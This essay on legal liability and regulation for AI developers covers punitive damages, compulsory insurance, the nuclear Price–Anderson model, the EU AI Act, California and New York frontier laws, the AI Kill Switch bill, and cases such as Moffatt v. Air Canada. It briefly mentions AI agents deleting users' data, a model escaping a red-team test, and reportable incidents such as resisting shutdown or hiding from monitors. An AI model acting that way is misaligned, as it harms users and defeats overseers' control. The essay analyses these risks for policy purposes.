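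Weil proposes that when a developer causes an accident small enough for it to pay for, courts should raise the damages to cover the larger risks that the accident reveals. Suppose a flaw in a model has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. The flaw also has a 10% chance of first causing a $5 million accident. If courts add $100 million in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer's expected costs rise by $10 million, which gives it a reason to fix the flaw before any catastrophe.

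This is a clever answer to the problem that nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. But it works only if the small accident comes first, the developer can pay $100 million, and the developer prevents the accident in a way that also makes the catastrophe less likely. The developer might instead spend $1 million on a filter that stops the small accident and does nothing about the catastrophe. The filter would save it $10.5 million in expected damages, but the public would lose the warning that the small accident would have given.

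Weil concedes this in the discussion of his post *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He thinks punitive damages should therefore depend heavily on how much reducing the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. That principle is right, but it would be hard for a court to apply. A jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, how bad it would be, and how closely it was related to the accident in the case. Experts disagree greatly about the chance of a catastrophe, and a tenfold error in that estimate would produce a tenfold error in the damages.

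Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. American courts ordinarily reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. The award in the example is twenty times the compensation, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional.

Weil (2024) still gives liability the leading role in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would use tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until there is proper regulation. Weil argues that liability directly addresses the central problem of frontier AI, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. He is right about harms that someone can detect and pay for. For catastrophes, his proposal makes liability depend on the same risk estimates that a regulator would need, but requires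 them only after an accident.

### Making developers buy insurance

Lawmakers could require a developer to show that it can pay, for example by holding a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that this may exclude firms that ought to be allowed to operate. A developer with basic safeguards causes $40 million of expected harm. If the agent were worth $80 million, a firm with $150 million in assets could easily cover the expected harm, but a rule requiring $1 billion would exclude it.

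Compulsory insurance avoids this problem by turning a small chance of a ruinous bill into a regular premium. Few judgment-proof firms would buy full cover voluntarily. For the developer with $150 million, 85% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

If the insurer can see which safeguards the developer has, a fair premium is $100 million with none, $40 million with basic ones and $30 million with full ones. With the cost of the safeguards included, the totals are $100 million, $60 million and $90 million, the same as for a developer that always pays for the harm. The developer therefore chooses basic safeguards, and it drops an agent worth only $50 million.

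Requiring insurance may do harm if the insurer cannot see the developer's safeguards. Without insurance, a developer with $400 million would build basic safeguards because they reduce its expected costs from $40 million to $36 million. Once it is fully insured at a premium that does not depend on its care, it has no financial reason to build them. Shavell used the example of a utility that trains its nuclear operators less well because its insurer cannot tell.

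An insurer can check fairly easily whether an agent needs approval before it deletes anything and whether backups are stored elsewhere, but it is much harder to check whether a model will behave differently outside its tests. Insurance is therefore likely to improve ordinary precautions more than control over a model's aims. Weil's plan, as described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. Someone would first have to measure those capabilities, which is a large part of what a safety regulator would do.

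### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Many insurers became more wary of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

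Insurers are more afraid of thousands of claims at once than of one very large claim, which they could probably survive. House fires in different cities are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict roughly how many it will pay for each year. But if thousands of businesses use AI agents that run on the same model, one flaw could hurt them all in the same week.

Other companies chose to insure AI risks. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began to sell cover for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combined insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. This is close to the arrangement Shavell would want, in which the insurer inspects the safeguards and sets the price to match, but these policies are mainly for businesses that use or sell AI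 products.

The largest developers had little insurance cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. The same year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times the reported maximum, to settle a copyright case brought by authors. If a law required developers to insure against a $1 billion accident, few insurers might offer cover. None would cover a trillion-dollar accident, so requiring developers to insure against one would amount to a ban.

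### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s, when private companies would not build nuclear reactors without protection from enormous claims. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 gave them that protection and set up a way of paying victims. In its current form, the scheme has three layers:

1. The operator of a large reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site.
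2. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all such reactors contribute, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor. This brings the total to about $16 billion.
3. Beyond that, the industry's liability ends and Congress decides what else to do.

In a sufficiently serious accident, operators also give up some of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs.

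The second layer is clever because every operator loses money if any one of them is careless. After Three Mile Island, the operators founded an institute that inspects their plants and compares their performance. AI developers might watch each other more closely if they shared costs in this way, but there are far fewer of them, so eight laboratories would have to risk $2 billion each to match the nuclear pool.

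The scheme does not solve the problem of catastrophe. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident, including the clean-up, at more than 20 trillion yen, roughly ten times the American pool. The limit on liability also subsidizes operators, who do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents they might cause. An AI version would likewise leave the public with the risk of catastrophe, which is the risk people worry about most.

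Congress relied on a federal regulator, rather than Price–Anderson, to keep reactors safe. The regulator licenses each reactor, sets rules for its design and operation, and can order it to shut down. Insurers and operators can also draw on decades of experience with reactors, whose physics is well understood. An AI developer might find Price–Anderson's cap on damages attractive, but the nuclear industry accepted inspections along with the cap.

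## What controls does the law require before any harm?

AI laws demand less of firms than American licensing demands of nuclear operators, but they work similarly. A duty to control has four parts: a threshold that determines which firms it covers, a safeguard or document those firms must have, someone who checks compliance, and a penalty that applies even if nobody is hurt.

A legislature worried in advance about deletions like the one at PocketOS could have required every large hosting company to ask for confirmation before deleting a storage volume. An inspector could test compliance in a minute by trying to delete one. If the host deleted it without asking, the regulator could fine the host, even though no customer had lost anything.

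Many AI laws require firms to explain what they are doing, because it is much harder to say which safeguards would make a powerful model safe. The table lists the main duties in Europe and the United States, and one bill that Congress has not passed.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Firms that supply or use AI for listed purposes, such as hiring | Manage risks, keep logs, meet standards of accuracy and security | Usually the supplier, then national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
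| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | The EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Developers using more than 10^26 operations, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report incidents | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
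| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Much the same, with faster incident reports | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | Firms whose system cost over $100 million in computing and earns $500 million a year | Be able to shut the system down | The Department of Homeland Security | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |

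### Europe's rules for risky uses

The AI Act bans some uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. The Act allows high-risk uses but attaches duties to them.

A company that sells software for sorting CVs has to identify the risks to applicants, use suitable training data, make the software keep logs, and give employers proper instructions. It also has to meet requirements for accuracy, cybersecurity and, under Article 14, human oversight. Before selling the software, the company must assess whether it meets these requirements and sign a declaration that it does. For most of the listed uses, no outsider has to confirm the declaration. National authorities can later demand the documents, order changes or take the software off the market, and no applicant has to prove first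 that the software was the reason she was rejected.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards detailing how companies should comply were late. Until 2 December 2027, a job applicant rejected by biased software has to rely mainly on discrimination and data protection law.

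### Europe's rules for powerful models

The Act treats general-purpose models separately because their developers cannot know every use in advance. Since August 2025, developers have had to document these models, inform the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them and test them with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

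The threshold of 10^25 operations is convenient because developers can work out before training whether a model will cross it. But the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, some models that the threshold was meant to cover will fall below it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, though it first has to find out that the model is dangerous.

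The Commission could not enforce these duties for a year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Naming the people in charge

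Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Commitment 8 of its safety chapter concerns who inside the company manages systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment, which divides the work into four responsibilities. The Code suggests who might hold each one:

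| Responsibility | What the holder does | Possible holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervises how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | The head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Helps the owners of the risk and checks their work | A chief risk officer who does not run the business creating the risk |
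| Assurance | Tells the board whether the arrangements are good enough | An internal or external auditor |

This part of a control law works by assigning responsibility. The company has to write down whose job safety is, so that managers don't assume it belongs to another department. A second measure requires the company to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This makes it harder to appoint a safety officer just to take the blame. A third calls for a healthy "risk culture", which will be much harder to check.

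The Commission's report concentrates on the division of roles because the Commission thinks this part of Commitment 8 needs the most clarification. The commitment does not give the risk officer a veto over releases. If the chief executive goes ahead with a release despite the risk officer's objection, the Commission can fine the company.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The plan must state, among other things, when a model's abilities become dangerous, what the developer will do about them, and how it protects unreleased weights. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of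 its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity.

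Legislators weakened the bill before it passed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. An earlier version, summarised on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) page, would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. The main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

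Under the narrower definition, the theft of a model's weights is now a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model that broke into a stranger's computers and copied files would probably not count either, unless it had also deceived its developer in a way that greatly increased the risk of catastrophe. A regulator would most want to hear about these near misses, since they can reveal a weakness before anybody is hurt.

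New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits* (Perlo, 2026) explains that both states require developers to create, publish and annually update plans for severe risks. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

### Publishing a plan and having one that works

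A law like SB 53, which holds developers to the plans they publish, gives them a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer promises that a person will read every transcript of an agent using the internet during testing, and reads 90% of them. Another promises to "monitor agents as appropriate" and reads 5%. The first has broken its plan, while the second can argue that it has complied. However, customers and journalists can compare the plans and embarrass the developers whose plans are vaguest.

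California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a plan and follow it, but mostly lets them decide how strict the plan should be. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul obtained amendments that removed this ban and brought the act closer to California's. The EU still requires developers to reduce systemic risk, so the AI Office can object that a plan is inadequate even if the developer follows it fully.

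Illinois's SB 315 adds annual third-party audits, starting in 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, calls the audits the first of their kind. The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own framework, so they should catch the developer that skipped a tenth of its transcripts, but they may find little to fault in one that promised almost nothing.

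Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that in August OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing and to strengthen security throughout development. The company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. A monitoring duty would be closer to a working safeguard, since an inspector could ask to see the monitor detect a problem.

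### The emergency shutdown bill

Congress has not agreed on a general AI law. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that this leaves AI regulation to state laws and general statutes, which can still be powerful. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the narrower *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. It would require a covered company to be able to stop its system running, cut off users and shut the system down completely. The company would have 15 days to report a serious incident. The Department of Homeland Security could then order the company to slow or stop the system, and could verify compliance by audit or inspection. The company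 could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile.

The basic fine would be up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million for defying an emergency order. These are serious penalties, but a company whose models earn $30 billion a year takes in about $82 million a day and could afford to disobey for a while. The department could also ask the attorney general to take a company that disobeys to court.

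Reportable incidents include resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding from a monitor, pursuing a goal that nobody intended, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Unlike California's definition, this one would cover some failures before they hurt anyone. But the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began in such a test and involved an unreleased model.

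The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that a test no longer qualifies as red-teaming once the model escapes that environment. The revenue threshold is a bigger problem. The bill covers a company only if it offers the system to others and earned $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this leaves out unreleased models, and perhaps a new model in its first year on sale. The draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI's disclosure, which may be why it fits the incident poorly. The department could revise the definitions by rule.

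In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the session ended. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January 2027.

As introduced, a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November, Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published a summary of a version that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones, but the text of that version had not been published by the end of the month.

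### Safety rules in a negligence case

A safety rule can make a later lawsuit easier to win. In many American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself if legislators passed the law to prevent that kind of accident and protect people like the claimant. In other states, a violation is only evidence of negligence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets courts presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety requirements.

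Requiring specific controls by law would solve part of a problem courts have with AI, which is that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care. If a law requires a working shutdown mechanism and a developer has none, the victim does not need an expert to explain why it should have had one. Even where a statute gives victims no right to sue for a breach, as McDermott says of SB 315, they may be able to use the breach in an ordinary negligence claim. They would still have to prove that the breach caused their loss, and some breaches, such as failing to publish a plan on time, rarely cause accidents.

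Plaintiffs can also use a developer's own plan against it, because American courts often accept a company's breach of its internal rules as some evidence of negligence. This gives the developer's lawyers another reason to keep the plan vague.

Complying with safety laws normally helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win. Courts tend to treat them as a minimum, because a careful firm may know of a danger that the legislature did not foresee. Legislators can make compliance a complete defence, but they should do so only if they are confident that the required controls are good enough.

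American law on medical devices shows one way to decide when regulatory review should limit a company's liability. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that patients can usually use state law to challenge the safety of a device if the federal regulator merely found it similar to one already on sale. In 2008 it held that they generally cannot if the regulator examined and approved the device in detail. Manufacturers get this protection in return for a demanding review, and a developer that has only published a plan has not been through a comparable one.

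### Illinois's offer of a liability shield

Illinois considered much more lenient terms for developers. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to involve either weapons, such as biological weapons, or an AI system acting by itself in a way that would be criminal for a human.

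To get this protection, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report summarising its risk assessments. The bill set no standard for the protocol's quality, and it let the developer redact trade secrets from both documents. Signing the EU's code, or letting a federal agency test its models, could also count as compliance.

Under the threshold, a developer whose carelessness let an agent do $900 million of criminal damage could have owed all of it, but it would have owed nothing if the same carelessness had led to $1.1 billion of damage. A developer that carelessly underestimates a danger is negligent but usually not reckless, so the shield would have protected many of the firms that negligence law is meant to deter.

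*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI had testified for the bill. A spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anat Lior told Munis that intent and recklessness are not the usual standard for highly dangerous activities and that the bill set a very low standard. Anthropic called the shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

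In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the shield. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes OpenAI's representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, as saying that the company had backed SB 3444 as a step towards consistent national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the shield for support. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which required the protocol and the report only as conditions for receiving the shield. Without the shield, the bill would have required almost nothing. OpenAI, like Anthropic, then endorsed SB 315, the bill with audits.

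The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May. SB 315 passed five days later.

The largest developers could pay $1 billion or more, so the shield in SB 3444 could deny victims substantial compensation even if no company could cover the full cost of a catastrophe. The bill also did not require the inspections or the shared fund that came with the nuclear industry's cap on liability.

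### Do these laws make anyone safer?

The most common objection to control laws is that regulators know less than developers, which is one of the factors in Shavell's comparison. The delay in the European standards gives this objection some support. If officials had fixed a detailed list of safeguards in 2024, much of it would have been out of date by 2026.

Letting each developer write its own plan uses the developer's knowledge but also lets it choose its own standard. A better approach is for the regulator to check results, which it can often do without knowing the best way to achieve them. It can order a shutdown drill and time it, or ask an outside team to try to steal a dummy file from the test environment. This works less well for a model's hidden aims, which even developers do not know how to test for reliably. For those, the regulator needs access to the model and its records, and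 the power to delay a release if the evidence is poor.

Another worry is that paperwork will replace safety. A company can employ many people to write frameworks and reports while its engineers carry on as before, and an auditor the company pays may not want to lose a customer. But documents can also expose weak safeguards. METR was able to criticise Anthropic's case for low risk because the company had written it down and shared it. It is therefore better to require specific claims with evidence than a general account of a developer's approach. Penalties for false statements, which SB 53 includes, also matter more when the statements are specific.

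Finally, controls can be expensive. OpenAI said that its stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules OpenAI wants could become a "moat" protecting it from smaller rivals. In a 2025 letter to California, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI had itself warned that early-stage companies often cannot absorb such costs, and asked the state to accept compliance with other governments' frameworks instead.

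Recognising an equivalent framework would save a developer from doing the same work twice, and is reasonable if the other framework is at least as strict. The revenue thresholds also spare small companies most of the expense, but they leave a small company with a very dangerous model largely unregulated. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

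## Whom does the law hold liable after harm?

A developer that breaks a safety law may pay a fine, but the fine goes to the state. Someone who wants compensation usually has to sue, using a kind of claim that courts already recognise, and most of these are much older than AI. The table lists the main kinds of claim, along with criminal law, and how far each depends on the defendant's control.

| Route | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Does the defendant's control matter? |
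|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, careless conduct, and a loss that it caused | Yes, but control at an earlier stage can be enough |
| Liability for an employee or agent | A wrong by somebody acting for the defendant | Control over the person's work matters, but control over the particular act does not |
| Product liability | A defect, damage, and a link between them | It helps to fix how long the maker stays liable |
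| Criminal law | A forbidden act, usually with intent, knowledge or recklessness | Yes, more than in the other three |

### An airline and its chatbot

After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt bought tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused to pay it.

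In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information. The customer, Moffatt, had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was inaccurate, that the airline had been careless in making it, and that relying on it was reasonable and led to a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the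 chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision binds no other court, and Air Canada made the case easy to decide by offering no evidence about how the chatbot worked. If the airline had shown that it tested the chatbot thoroughly and that such errors were extremely rare, Moffatt might have failed to prove carelessness. Arguing that nobody at the airline chose the words would not have helped, because the airline chose to put the chatbot on its site and could have checked its answers to common questions.

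Moffatt also had an advantage that many victims of AI lack. Courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for pure financial loss, meaning lost money not caused by injury or property damage. They make an exception when a business gives careless information directly to a customer who relies on it. A traveller stranded because PocketOS's booking records had vanished would have a much weaker negligence claim against Anthropic, which had never dealt with the traveller.

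Sometimes a victim mainly wants a false statement to stop. Under German law, a claimant can usually get an injunction without proving carelessness, so a company gains little by showing that it could not have predicted what its AI would write. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI because its chatbot, Grok, had wrongly written that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. In the same month a Frankfurt court refused a medical association's request for an injunction over one of Google's AI summaries about cosmetic surgery, because it did not think the summary was wrong when read as a whole.

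### Employees, agents and software

An employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired them carefully and had forbidden the act. A firm is not normally liable in this way for an independent contractor. Courts distinguish employees from contractors partly by how much control the firm has over how they do the work.

There is a technical obstacle to applying employer liability to AI agents, though it looks like a natural fit. An employer is liable for a wrong that somebody else committed, and software has no legal duties to breach. A court can avoid the problem by treating what the software did as the firm's own conduct, which is roughly what the tribunal did with Air Canada. Contract law has taken this approach for decades. Most American states have a statute under which software can make a binding contract for the person using it, even if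 no human reviewed the deal.

Extending employers' liability to AI agents would give victims a simple claim against deployers, but much would depend on whether the court compared the agent to an employee or an independent contractor. If it compared an agent bought from a vendor to an independent contractor, the deployer could argue that it had left all the details to the vendor and so owed nothing. A firm that monitored the agent closely would look more like an employer and so might be more likely to be held liable.

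A software vendor may be liable as an agent of its customers. Derek Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer had rejected him, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He claimed that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. She saw no good reason to treat a decision differently because software had made it. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

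### California's ban on blaming the machine

California has legislated against arguments like Air Canada's. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it autonomously caused the alleged harm.

The statute does not make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much other people were at fault. Suppose a developer's agent robs a bank after a user asks it to make money. The developer cannot argue that it owes nothing because the agent chose to rob the bank, but it can still argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the danger, or that the user ignored clear warnings.

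AB 316 lets defendants argue that a harm was unforeseeable, but not that the AI caused it autonomously. In practice these arguments overlap. A defendant who says "the agent did something nobody could have predicted" is partly making both, and judges will have to separate them. The ban on the autonomy defense may not change many results, since few courts seem inclined to excuse a machine's owner because the machine acted independently. Its main value is probably in saving claimants the expense of litigating the issue.

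### When is an app a product?

Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, so in principle a claimant does not need to show that the maker was careless. American courts recognise defects in manufacture, design and warnings. In design cases, many of them ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design, which is close to asking whether the maker was negligent. Courts have also long disagreed about whether software is a product.

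*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was an important test of liability. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the constitution protects speech and that the app was a service.

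Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of an age check or of a way to exclude indecent conversations, but not for claims about ideas that the characters expressed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let the claims against Google continue. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed to the underlying model, which could make Google a component manufacturer, and that it knew of the dangers and gave substantial help anyway.

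The judge was deciding only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, would support a claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the death. The distinction between design and ideas may also be hard to maintain, because a model's training is part of its design and determines which ideas a character is likely to express to a lonely teenager.

Congress could settle whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify it as one and let victims sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided that the developers publish certain details about those models. Congress has passed neither bill,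 and both will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

### Europe's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually known as the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and replaces a law from 1985. It applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). A model already on sale by then stays under the old rules, though courts may have to decide how much a developer can change it before it counts as a new product.

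Suppose a family asks an AI agent to free up space on their computer, and it deletes the only copies of their photographs. The family must prove that the agent was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects it.

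The family could not easily prove any of this from the outside, so the directive gives them some help:

- If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs, in a form they can understand. Judges have to protect trade secrets and keep the order proportionate.
- If the company does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also presumes this if the agent obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
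- If the agent was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, the family only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut all of these presumptions, but they still reverse a major advantage that AI companies have in court, because withholding information about a system now counts against the defendant. A company that never kept logs is in a better position than one that hides them, because a court can only order a company to disclose what it has. A duty to keep logs, like the one in the AI Act for high-risk systems, would close that gap.

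The family could sue the company that sells the agent and, if the model was defective, the model's developer. If either company is outside the EU, the family can sue its importer or authorised representative. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer, which could include a firm that retrains an open model. No contract can take away the family's rights under the directive.

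### Updates and undiscoverable defects

Under the old law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its hands. The new directive removes this defence if the cause was software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, and was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, whether or not it does. A developer that runs a model on its own servers therefore stays liable as long as it keeps the model running.

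The directive is harder to apply to open models. A developer can publish corrected weights but cannot make anybody install them, and a court might or might not call that an ability to supply updates. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist is exempt, but a company that gives a model away to attract customers probably is not. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reaches the same tentative conclusion about free tools on a company's website. He is advising very small Austrian firms, for which he thinks the directive matters more than the AI Act.

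If continuing liability depends on control, a developer has some reason to give up control of a product early. The developer would still be liable for defects already present at that point, including a tendency, trained into the model, to take destructive shortcuts.

Manufacturers also have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This restores some of the protection that strict liability removes, and it could matter a great deal for AI, where developers often say that a model's behaviour surprised them. The test is objective, so a developer that did not know about a defect is still liable if somebody using the best available methods could have found it. The developer must also show that the defect remained undiscoverable the whole time the product was under its control, so the defence weakens each time a similar accident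 is reported. Member states that already exclude the defence may continue to do so, and others may exclude it for specific kinds of product. Finland will keep its long-standing exclusion, while Germany is keeping the defence for most products, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

### Harms that the directive leaves out

Only human beings can claim for their own losses, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. Property used exclusively for work does not count, nor does data used for professional purposes.

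If PocketOS had been a European company after the deadline, neither it nor the rental firms could have claimed under the directive for its deleted database. The law professor whose agent erased a syllabus probably couldn't claim either, because the lost files were for work. The family could claim for the photographs, even if the loss was small, because the directive drops the old €500 threshold for property damage.

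The directive also doesn't cover pure financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's position, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures somebody, but not if the agent only loses their money. According to the preamble, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves give rise to a claim, so a job applicant rejected by biased software has to rely on other laws.

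Another gap concerns unreleased models. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A developer whose model escapes from a test on American servers could argue that it did neither, even if the model then damaged a European's computer.

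### Which countries are late?

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026. By Reed Smith's count, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about August, and twelve more states had draft laws. Seven others, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps but had not published a draft. Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

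Germany's parliament adopted its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October, but the government had not introduced a bill by 4 December.

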